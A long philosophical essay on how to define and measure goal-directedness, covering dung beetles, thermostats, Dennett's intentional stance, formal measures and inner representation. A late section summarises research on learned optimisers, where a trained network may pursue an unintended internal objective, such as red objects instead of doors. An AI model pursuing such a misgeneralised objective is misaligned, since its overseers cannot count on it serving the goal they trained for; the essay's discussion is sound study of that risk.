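Their best case is the dung beetle. A beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it. At night it keeps a straight course by the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented. An explanation that covered only the beetle's eyes, nerves and muscles would leave out the Milky Way, which it steers by. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) grants that these body parts are necessary too, since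 without them the beetle could not move away from the pile.

But an animal's goal is different from the cues it steers by. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches can swim through the same magnetic field to different places, and a beetle could use the Milky Way as well to return to the pile as to leave it. In both cases the destination depends on something in the animal. The shape of a bowl does determine where a marble ends up, so field theory fits the marble better than the turtle.

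Babcock and McShea could reply that a field can lie inside the organism, since it need only be external to the thing it directs. They already count wants and intentions as fields. This would account for the turtles, but it makes the theory much less distinctive, because many of its opponents also think that an animal's wants direct its movements.

### Basins and targets

Alex Flint's definition of an "optimizing system", in *The ground of optimization*, is about as inclusive but does not require anything to do the directing. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, such as builders and their bricks. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house.

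One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If we change the guess to 5 mid-run, it returns to 1.414. The basin is smaller than Flint claims, which is every number that the computer can store. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 30 makes the later guesses grow without limit.

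The definition excludes some things. Rolling billiard balls come to rest, but if we move one while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else. If we nudge a satellite into a new orbit, it stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't bring back a drop that has got out.

A ball in a valley still qualifies as an optimising system, but only a weak one. Flint grades these systems by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large, and a barrier stops the ball. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But adding the robot also adds a weakness, since a small fault in its memory could disable the system.

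Flint also asks whether a very small change would give the system a different target, and calls this retargetability. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's ball somewhere else, but no comparable change to a valley will do so. Retargetability distinguishes a thermostat from a marble better than orthogonality does, because we can turn the thermostat's dial without altering the heater or the room. It is, however, a poor test for organisms. A tree is robust enough to grow back after someone cuts it off at the base, but we would have to change the DNA in all its cells to give it leaves of a different shape. Retargetability depends on whether a system keeps its target in one accessible place, which has little to do with how reliably the system reaches it.

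As Flint acknowledges, the definition is very close to that of an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into from nearby states. This is useful because mathematicians already know a great deal about attractors, but it is also a problem because attractors are everywhere. A metal bar that is hot at one end settles to an even temperature, as it would from almost any other starting pattern. *Defining optimization* observes that most attempts to define optimisation include such simple attractors, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

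The size of a basin also depends on how we describe the system. If we include extra variables that always fall quickly to zero, the basin gets larger but the target stays the same size, so the system looks like a better optimiser although nothing about it has changed.

### Failed, abandoned and impossible goals

All these accounts identify a goal by where a system tends to end up, but many systems never reach their goals. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears, its behaviour fits waiting for a bird just as well as waiting for a mouse. As Tugby explains, the natural solution is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. By this test, catching a mouse is the cat's goal if it would have caught one that came out.

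But suppose that if a mouse had appeared, the cat's owner would have brought out some salmon at that moment, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The conditional is then false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. The philosopher Lowell Nissen gives a similar case, in which someone means to unlock a door but would give up if they saw a formidable lock.

Tugby shows that philosophers ran into the same difficulty with dispositions, such as being fragile or electrically live. A wire can be live even if a safety device would cut the power the instant a conductor touched it, so being live can't simply mean that current would flow on contact. David Lewis's solution was to ask what would happen if the thing kept the relevant inner properties for long enough. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if it went on wanting the mouse, which deals with the salmon example.

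A behavioural test doesn't handle every case. A bird of prey might always try to kill but only wound, because its prey casts confusing shadows. The bird's inner state stays the same throughout, and it behaves exactly as if wounding were its goal. Similarly, a cat waiting at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it wasn't waiting for cream.

Tugby therefore suggests that goal-directedness may be a real disposition, or "power", of complex systems, and that statements about what a system would do are true because it has this power. A system can have a power directed at an outcome that never happens, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. This account allows for failure, but it doesn't help identify the goal. An observer still has to work out whether the bird's power is for killing or for wounding from what the bird does and would do. Tugby also notes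 that if the required plasticity and persistence are low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, including the marble's.

Abandoned goals are less of a problem for measuring goal-directedness than for defining it. An experimenter can measure the cat's persistence before the salmon arrives, and Lee and McShea restrict their measures to periods when an entity's way of responding is stable.

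Impossible goals are harder for these measures to handle. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which cannot be done. No state of the world would meet that goal, so there is no basin around it and no way to count moves towards it. Tugby admits that it is unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible. Babcock and McShea could say that the mathematicians' intentions directed them, but then the intentions alone would explain the goal-directedness. On any account, we know what the mathematicians were trying to do because they had an idea of it. That is a good reason to think that people have goals in a further sense that these measures miss. It is a much weaker objection to using the measures on bacteria, because we have no reason to attribute impossible goals to them.

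### How the five cases score

The marble passes every behavioural test here except robustness to a wider range of disturbances, such as a barrier in its path. To deny that it is goal-directed at all, one has to appeal to how it works inside.

A thermostat also passes if we follow Lee and McShea in treating temperature changes as movements. It is easier to retarget than the marble but hardly more robust, because it has only one response.

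In a channel experiment, *E. coli* showed a weak but consistent bias toward higher concentrations of an attractant. The bacteria cannot use this attractant as food, so the experiment is evidence that they head for higher concentrations of the chemical, but not that they head for nourishment.

The digger wasp has no single score for persistence, because persistence is always relative to a goal and a set of conditions. She could score high for getting back to her burrow and low for stocking it.

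A hungry rat and a rat acting from habit will both find their way to the lever from anywhere in the cage, so their paths could give identical values of *P* and *Q*. Dickinson's test tells them apart by making the food less attractive, but neither formula has a term for how attractive the food is.

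## Is the goal in the system or in the observer's description?

Lee and McShea had to name a goal before they could measure how strongly a bacterium pursued it, and they couldn't use their formulas to check whether they had named the right one. Dennett thought that goals always depend on an observer in a similar way. In his view, a system has beliefs and goals if crediting it with them is a good way to predict what it will do. Only someone who adopts this method of prediction can see the goals, but the claim that a system has them is still testable, because we can check whether the method predicts what the system does.

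### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett proposed an early version of the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His best-known account, *True Believers* (1981), describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when she expects a pan left on the burner to boil dry. The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, we can no longer assume that it will work as designed, and we have to return to the physical stance.

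The intentional stance has four steps.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then takes in whatever they believe to be the best means to these.
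4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as the evidence requires. Dennett points out that this strategy works on people almost all the time, and that trappers use it on other mammals. It even works on a clam, which keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. It seldom lets us predict a single action, but he estimates that in chess it usually rules out about 90 per cent of the legal moves.

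### Compression and real patterns

An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Few people would take this literally, although thinking of it this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. We need a way to tell a real goal from a useful figure of speech, and Dennett (1991) approaches this in *Real Patterns* by asking what makes any pattern real.

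His example is a frame of 900 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows a series of black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. With 1 dot in 100 wrong, an efficient list takes about 73 bits. With a quarter of them wrong it takes about 730, which is still a saving, but with half of them wrong it takes 900, which saves nothing.

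Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If the dots in an image form bars, for example, the bars are real even if animals with different eyes don't notice them. He takes the same view of beliefs and goals, and calls it "mild realism". On this view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour, and it can be real even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it piece by piece.

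He tests this on imaginary Martians who can predict everything people do, particle by particle, without thinking about what anyone wants. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his argument, the example shows that goals are partly relative to the observer, since the Martians don't need them to make predictions. But the Martians could predict every movement of a woman buying a train ticket from a machine and still miss that she would have gone to the counter if the machine had been broken. They would have to run a second calculation to find that out, and a third to find out what she would have done if the counter had been closed too.

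### Thermostats and lecterns

Critics object that Dennett's test lets in too much. He himself says that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. He also imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it were rational, it would stand still, as lecterns do.

Dennett replies that saying the lectern wants to stay at the centre gives us no predictions we didn't already have. We knew it would stay where it was, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. This seems right, and the description also predicts the wrong thing if we push the lectern into a corner. The lectern stays there, but something that wanted to be at the centre would come back, or at least resist.

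Dennett accepts that a thermostat has beliefs, but they have so little content that nothing about the switch itself ties them to temperature. If we connect the same control mechanism to a float in a water tank, "too cold" becomes "too low". The more senses and ways of acting a system has, the harder it is to reinterpret its states like this. Dennett thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, with "no magic moment" at which real beliefs appear.

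The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", we should attribute a goal only if it groups together cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and it isn't credible that one chemical mechanism covers all of these cases and no others, so we can say that the animal wants food. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip that bends as it cools covers every case in which we might say that the thermostat wants more heat, so the goal adds nothing. This is a better reason for excluding the thermostat than a feeling that it is too simple. An awkward consequence is that if physiologists discovered one mechanism behind all of an animal's food-seeking, we would have to stop saying that it wants food.

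### Food in one of four arms

How much evidence for a goal does successful prediction provide? Suppose an experimenter puts food in a randomly chosen arm of a four-arm maze, and an animal goes to the arm with the food in 9 trials out of 10.

If the animal chooses at random, each choice has a probability of 1/4, so these ten choices have a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The hypothesis that it seeks food has to allow for mistakes, so we can give the arm with the food a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three arms 1/30. The same ten choices then have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 1/30, or about 0.013. They are therefore about 13,500 times as probable if the animal seeks food as if it chooses at random.

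This is also a measure of compression. Listing the ten choices takes 20 bits, at two bits each. Someone who knows where the food was and uses the hypothesis can list them in about 6.3 bits. This saves 13.7 bits, and 2 to the power of 13.7 is about 13,500. We have to subtract from that saving the bits needed to state the hypothesis.

But an animal that follows the smell of food will make the same choices if the smell is always strongest in the arm with the food. "Follows the smell" then gives the ten choices the same probability as "seeks food", a ratio of 1 to 1, so the 13,500 is evidence against random choice but not against following the smell.

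To test whether an animal seeks food or only follows its smell, we could seal the food in one arm of a maze and blow its smell out of another. If the animal goes to the smell, it isn't tracking the food directly, but it might still want food and expect to find it there. If it does want food, it should stop following the smell after finding enough empty arms, and it should lose interest when full. We could protect the smell hypothesis by adding that the animal follows the smell only when it is hungry and the smell has recently led to food. But with enough of these conditions, the rule becomes a roundabout way of saying that the animal seeks food.

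### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a comparison of this kind. They describe a device by a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. They describe an agent by a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and assume that the agent usually takes the action that leads to the highest score. Every system can be described both ways, and they ask which description fits better.

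To answer this, they average over many possible devices and many possible agents. If *D* is the average probability that the devices give to the observed behaviour, *A* is the average for the agents, and both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Averaging removes a flaw in the calculation above, which used an error rate of 0.1 because we already knew that the animal had made one mistake in ten. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. For *T* trials with *m* mistakes, and one best arm out of four each time, the ten choices then have a probability of

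(1/3)ᵐ × 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/(number of ways to place *m* mistakes among *T* trials).

With ten trials and one mistake, this is 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/330. "Seeks food" still beats random choice, but by about 3,200 to 1.

The devices in their experiments are tables that give a separate response for each situation. Here the table has one response for each of the four places the smell might come from, with no assumption about what any response will be. Suppose the food was in two of the arms three times each and in the other two twice each, and the mistake came when it was in one of the arms used three times. Their formula for devices then gives the ten choices a probability of 1/120,000.

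| Hypothesis | Probability of the ten choices | Ratio to random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.00000095 | 1 |
| Has a separate response for each place the smell comes from | 0.0000083 | 9 |
| Seeks food, error rate unknown | 0.0030 | 3,200 |
| Seeks food, error rate 0.1 | 0.013 | 13,500 |
| Goes to the strongest smell, error rate 0.1 | 0.013 | 13,500 |

"Seeks food" now beats the table of responses by about 360 to 1, although a table with the right entries would produce exactly the same behaviour. The table does worse because all four of its entries have to be right. "Goes to the strongest smell" requires only one thing to be right, so if we allow it as a device, "seeks food" loses its advantage.

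Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated triangle moving around a walled grid, with four coloured balloons as its only possible goals. The devices reacted to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. These odds rose to about 98,000 to 1 when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions to walls would have been very unlikely to get it there.

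In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with only a single goal explained this badly, and the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal, the odds for the same movements favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. Enormous odds can therefore result from a poor choice of alternative explanations as easily as from strong evidence for a goal.

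In a more general version, a device starts with a weight of 2 to the power of −*L*, where *L* is the length of its description in bits. This is Dennett's idea of compression again. Describing a Go-playing network as a device, for example, takes a huge table of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a problem. If we allow every possible program as a device, one of them will work out how to reach a goal and then do it. Describing any agent as a device then takes only as many extra bits as describing that program, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they need, which weakens this result. One could equally conclude that a device containing such a program is what we meant by an agent.

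### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it optimises that function. The paper compares this hypothesis only with random choice.

The supposition is vague, since a system can optimise well or badly. They therefore consider every average score that the system could achieve, and for each one take the most random way of choosing that achieves it. Randomness here is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are, and using the most random option avoids assuming anything beyond the score. For a single choice among *n* options, their measure is

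MEG = the average of ln *p* − ln(1/*n*),

where *p* is the probability that the best-fitting of these models gave to the option the system actually chose. When there are several choices, the values add up.

In the maze, the most random way of being right nine times in ten is to spread the mistakes evenly over the other three arms, as we did above. This gives

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(1/30) + ln 4 = 0.95

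for each trial, out of a possible 1.39 for an animal that always finds the food. Ten trials give 9.5, and *e* to the power of 9.5 is about 13,500. The measure is the strength of evidence against random choice, on a logarithmic scale.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for random choices and for anything the system can't affect, and reaches its maximum for a system that always takes the only best option. Reliable avoidance can also score highly. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as much as one that always runs towards it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. In a simulation, the score fell when they made the target region larger, which makes sense because more of the possible routes would then have hit it anyway.

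If we compare it only with random choice, however, a marble gets the maximum score when we count rolling left and rolling right as its options, because it always takes the one that leads downhill. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If we let the utility depend on a system's own actions, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input is maximally goal-directed towards those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

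### A goal for every system

Neither method settles whether any behaviour is so clearly goal-directed, or so clearly not, that every reasonable observer would have to agree. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that no behaviour forces such agreement if we require only consistency.

One approach assumes an observer who knows the probability of each response a system could give to any series of inputs. The observer then invents an environment that takes the system's actions and returns things for it to sense. This environment also contains a success signal that the system can't see. The observer may credit the system with the corresponding beliefs and goal if its behaviour maximises the chance of success occurring at least once. The invented environment need not resemble the real one, since it represents what the system supposedly believes.

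Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if nothing the system does affects its chance of success, all behaviour is equally good. They also prove that whenever a system's inputs fully determine its responses, there is an environment in which its behaviour is better than any other. They construct this environment by crediting the system with the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would reduce its chance of success to zero.

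This generalises Dennett's lectern example into a theorem. It also means that knowing more about a system's behaviour can never by itself rule out a goal, because the observer in the proof already knows all of that behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no way to judge one interpretation better or more natural than another. So it doesn't refute Dennett, who always relied on such a comparison, but it does show how much his view depends on it. A lectern-style interpretation has to list everything the system does in order to say what the system believes, so it gives no shorter description of the behaviour.

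In this framework, an animal's goal can affect how an observer updates the beliefs they attribute to it. Suppose the animal has probably already succeeded but can't tell, and a second success is worth nothing. One action would work only if it has already succeeded, and the other only if it hasn't. It should choose the second action, even though that one is less likely to work. The observer can therefore update the animal's beliefs as if it had learned that it hadn't succeeded yet. Because the goal has affected these beliefs, they differ from an impartial estimate of the facts, which makes it even harder to infer the animal's beliefs and goal separately from its behaviour.

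### Whether agency depends on a frame

Two papers from 2025 conclude that every part of judging whether a system is goal-directed depends on an observer's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argues that applying each one requires a choice that the facts about the system don't settle.

- An agent has a boundary. But when someone explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
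- It is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies it as the source can depend on which variables we put in the model.
- It has a goal. But a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat with a fixed output of 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.
- It adapts to its inputs. But we can describe a rule that gives a different response to each input either as adapting or as a single fixed rule.

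They call a set of such decisions a reference frame and say the choice of frame is arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their main claim.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score like MacDermott and colleagues' shows only how well a model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. Because no route is better than any other, the measure can't distinguish the mouse's search from aimless wandering. They say this makes the definition too permissive, but the mouse scores zero, so the measure misses a goal that the mouse has.

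Their more serious objection is that we can add conditions to a goal indefinitely, and most of them make no difference to what the mouse has done so far. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. That is a good reason to distrust the measure outside simple cases, but a quantity can exist even if it is too hard to compute.

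Looking inside a system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because a network's weights determine everything it does. They must therefore contain the answer in some form, even if these classifiers couldn't extract it.

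### What a realist can answer

A realist, who thinks that goals are in the system, can accept that frames matter and still deny that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen one, a car's speed is a fact about the car. The realist's case is even stronger for agency, because some frames for agency give better predictions than others, whereas physicists can make the same predictions from any frame of reference. If we say that the broken thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we will wrongly expect it to produce more heat on a cold night, as a working one would.

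Interfering with a system also helps us specify its goal more precisely. We can swap the cheese for cream cheese, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still makes the journey. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but every measurement has limited precision, and a table still has a length even though no ruler can measure it exactly.

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) give an argument that doesn't depend on any human habit of seeing minds in things. They imagine a scientist who has no concept of a goal. She studies a small blob on the floor below two chutes 10 centimetres apart. In each trial a ball comes out of one chute within five seconds, and in more than 90 per cent of trials the blob is already directly under that chute. She knows the blob's top speed but nothing about how it works.

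If the blob's top speed is 2 centimetres a second and it will be under the left chute after five seconds, then after three seconds it can be at most 4 centimetres from the chute. The midline is 5 centimetres from the chute, so the blob must already be on the left. The scientist has used only a reliable regularity and a speed limit to predict what the blob will do from where it will end up, which is how we reason about goals. If she then learns that the blob can respond only to certain signals, she can mislead it with false ones. To predict where it goes, she has to imagine that the signals were accurate and ask what movement would then have put it under the ball, so the imagined situation plays the part of a belief.

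This shows that physical facts can make it rational to reason in terms of goals. Whether we need to do so still depends partly on what the observer knows, because someone who knew the blob's mechanism could predict its movement from its present state without referring to a goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a further limit. If we know what an agent wants, and it chooses well when we change its circumstances, we can infer its picture of the world from the points at which its choices switch. If we know neither its goal nor its picture of the world, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

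It is therefore too strong to call the attribution of a goal arbitrary. Observers choose where to draw the system's boundary, what to record and which hypotheses to compare, but not how the system responds when they move the food or which hypothesis predicted that response. Saying that a system has a goal is best understood as claiming that this goal predicts its behaviour, including its response to interference, better than the rival hypotheses we have thought of. Such a claim can be true, but a better hypothesis can later overturn it.

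### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most ambitious attempt to describe goal-directed systems in a single formula. It treats a system that keeps itself going as if it had a model of what causes its sensations. If *x* is what the system senses, *z* is the hidden cause and *q* is its current estimate of *z*, then the free energy is

*F* = (distance of *q* from the best estimate of *z* given *x*) − ln *p*(*x*).

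The distance is never negative, and −ln *p*(*x*) is the "surprise", which is large when *x* has a low probability under the model. A system can therefore reduce *F* by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses what its model predicts.

Critics complain that the free energy principle fits everything. Defenders such as Beni and Friston (2024) partly agree, accepting in *Carving teleology at its joints* that we can also describe the weather and evolution as minimising free energy. They attribute real goals to systems whose models have enough depth in time to work out what would happen if the system acted differently. This allows people to have goals but excludes the weather. The distinction seems sensible, but it depends on the added requirement of planning, since the free energy principle applies to both.

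The principle has a similar difficulty accounting for what systems want. If systems only avoided surprise, we would expect them to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the standard reply, which adds a value for gaining information and a separate distribution to represent the observations the system prefers. But almost any set of preferences about observations can be written this way. We can therefore use the mathematics to write down a goal we have found by other means, but not to determine which systems have goals.

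### The five cases

The physical stance predicts the marble's motion better than any goal does. If the marble's goal were to be at the bottom, it would stop there, but it usually rolls past and some way up the other side. The marble scores highly for goal-directedness only if the goal is compared with random motion alone.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. Levine suggests testing the two descriptions by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It will then go on cooling a room that is already too cold. The first description, which treats the thermostat as a device, predicts this if "start heating" is read as "close the switch". The second doesn't, so the device description is slightly better.

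Each movement of the bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel gives only a tiny amount of evidence, about 0.0008 on MacDermott and colleagues' scale. Over the 27,560 movements in one band of the channel, this adds up to odds of about 3 billion to one against random swimming. Those odds are an overestimate, because successive movements within a single run aren't independent. In any case, the serious alternative to a goal is a rule such as "turn less often when the concentration is rising", which predicts the same drift and also helps predict when the bacteria will turn.

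A digger wasp ends up with a stocked burrow whether she is following a fixed routine or trying to provide for her young, so her ordinary behaviour fits both descriptions. Only interference, such as taking away some of the prey, can show which is correct.

The rat is the clearest case where attributing a goal helps predict behaviour. "Presses the lever when it sees it" and "presses to get food it wants" fit the rat's training equally well, but they predict different results in Dickinson's test. If the rat stops pressing, only the second description could have predicted it.

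## Must a goal be represented inside the system?

Two rats may press a lever equally often in training, one out of habit and the other because it wants the food. Dickinson's test can tell them apart by making the food less attractive. The lever and the cage are the same for both, so the difference must be inside the rats. The obvious suggestion is that only the rat that wants the food acts on an inner state that represents the food as its goal.

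Okasha thinks the problem is general, because what a system does leaves its goal largely undetermined. We could also consider what it would do in other circumstances, but he thinks philosophers' experience with similar problems favours appealing directly to what is inside the system. He also points out that people often have goals without showing the behavioural signs of them. Someone who starts learning the piano, stops after a week and takes up chess has shown very little persistence, but learning the piano was still their goal for that week.

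Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have no inner cause in common, people must group them together because of how they look. A firefly's mating display and an immune system producing T cells might share only a resemblance to someone pursuing an aim.

### Mayr's evolved program

Mayr attributed goal-directed processes to an evolved, mainly genetic program, which he made part of his definition of "teleonomic". The program encodes the endpoint of the process and exists before the process begins, so no future event has to cause a present one. Inheritance fixes closed programs, but animals can modify open ones by learning.

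Nagel objected that Mayr's definition lets in too much, because the knee-jerk reflex also follows an inherited program but the kick has no goal. Mayr also wanted to exclude automatic processes but include the workings of a clock, and Nagel thought no consistent rule would do both. His main objection was that nobody can see the program when they judge that a salmon is heading home, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha rightly rejects this argument, because how we recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. For example, people could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

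A more serious problem, from biology, is that gene activity often depends on conditions outside the genome, so it is hard to maintain that a program in the DNA starts and directs the process. Calling the program open doesn't help, since Mayr still needs it to initiate the behaviour. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) also object in *Mistakes in action* that a definition that requires a genetic program would prejudge whether a behaviour is inherited or learned. Some bird species inherit their song and others learn it, and biologists have to investigate to find out which. Mayr could reply that a learned song comes from an open program, but then "program" covers almost anything inside an animal that shapes its behaviour.

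### An inner state that stands for the goal

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea that the cause of goal-directed behaviour lies inside the system, but replacing the program with a representation. In the simplest case, the system has an inner state that represents the goal. The system compares this goal with the actual state of affairs and acts to change that state of affairs. The representation needn't be conscious, since cognitive scientists often attribute representations to parts of the brain whose workings nobody is aware of. Okasha says that some, but not all, goal-directed animal behaviour works this way.

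An inner state can cause behaviour without representing anything. One useful sign of a representation is that it can fail to match the world and still guide what the system does. A thermostat's dial shows this sign to a limited degree, because a setting of 20 degrees keeps the heating running while the room is at 15. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl does not show it, because no separate part of the system is set to "bottom" while the marble is somewhere else.

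The proposal is much harder to apply to embryos. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that a process can have a goal if it comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole's genetic material does not resemble a desire to become a frog in any useful sense. Some philosophers say that genes represent the bodies they help to build, but this is more controversial than saying that brains represent things. Okasha accepts that if no inner representation covers all the usual examples, those examples don't form a natural kind. Accepting this seems better than broadening the meaning of "representation" to include tadpoles.

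### Mistakes and inner standards

Hill and colleagues start from the fact that a goal-directed activity can go wrong by happening too early, too late, too weakly or in response to the wrong thing. They want biologists to describe this feature before looking for its causes, so their definition of goal-directedness doesn't require representation.

Many mistakes are possible because organisms respond to what Hill and colleagues call markers, signs of the things that matter to them. Blood platelets, for example, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. They cannot detect the wound itself, so if a fatty deposit in an artery presents the same sequence, they form a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery. Similarly, toads approach a rectangle that moves along its longer axis, whether or not it is a worm.

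A blood clot in the wrong place is a mistake because it does the organism no good, whether or not anything in a platelet represents a sealed wound. A young male zebra finch, by contrast, seems to measure his mistakes against a stored standard. He learns his father's song and practises it thousands of times. Researchers recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, and found that they were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song, even without food or any other outside reward. This suggests that a note can be wrong by the bird's own standard even if no female ever hears it.

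Nest building may work the same way, since a bird can't wait to see whether its chicks survive before correcting the nest. In zebra finches, the male brings most of the material and the female modifies his work. Hill and colleagues predict that she compares the nest with an inner standard as she does this, but nobody has tested the prediction. She might instead follow simple rules about the part of the nest in front of her. Song is therefore much better evidence for an inner standard than nest building is.

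### Optimisers that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), defines an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Most plants don't meet this definition, because evolution has selected their responses in advance. People do, and they can search for ways to achieve things that evolution never favoured, such as having no children.

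The paper is about neural networks, which a training process adjusts until they perform well. One of its examples shows why a network's internal objective might matter. Suppose we train a network to find the door in a maze, and every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would lead to the same behaviour during training. If we then put it in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may search just as skilfully for the red objects instead of the door.

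Two examples from the researcher Daniel Filan support looking inside a system to decide whether it is an optimiser. Suppose a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap then optimises the amount of water in the bottle. A man's liver also optimises his bank balance, because he would earn much less without a working liver, and the liver could do little else to make him richer. The definition by search excludes both, because neither the cap nor the liver searches for anything.

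These examples refute a crude behavioural definition, but a better one can deal with them. If the man loses his job, his liver does nothing to restore his income. The cap doesn't put spilled water back either, which is why *The ground of optimization* can exclude it without mentioning search. The advantage of looking inside is that we might identify an optimiser from its design before it acts.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes a counterexample to sufficiency from the AI researcher Rohin Shah: an agent that searches through its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A. The agent searches and has an objective, but it hardly has a goal in the ordinary sense, because its search ignores the effects of those actions.

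Chess is a problem for the claim that a system must search to reach a goal well. Programmers have worked out the best move in every position with only a few pieces left and stored the results in tables. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays these endings perfectly without searching. But if we change the rules so that the winner is whoever loses all their pieces first, the table becomes useless, while a searching program needs only a new objective. Search is therefore one way of reaching a goal well, and it matters most when the goal or the circumstances change.

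### Conant and Ashby's theorem

To choose between options in advance, a system needs a way to predict where each would lead. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by Conant and Ashby (1970), makes the much broader claim that anything that controls a system successfully and simply must be a model of it. They thought this gave neuroscientists a proof that the brain models its environment.

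In their theorem, *S* is what happens in the system, *R* is what the regulator does, and *Z* is the outcome, which depends on both. The probability of each value of *S* is fixed. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of *Z*, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose a regulator responds to the same value of *S* in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever of the two outcomes was already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator can't have been optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore always produce the same outcome from the same value of *S*. If several actions would produce that outcome, we can simplify the regulator by picking one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each value of *S*.

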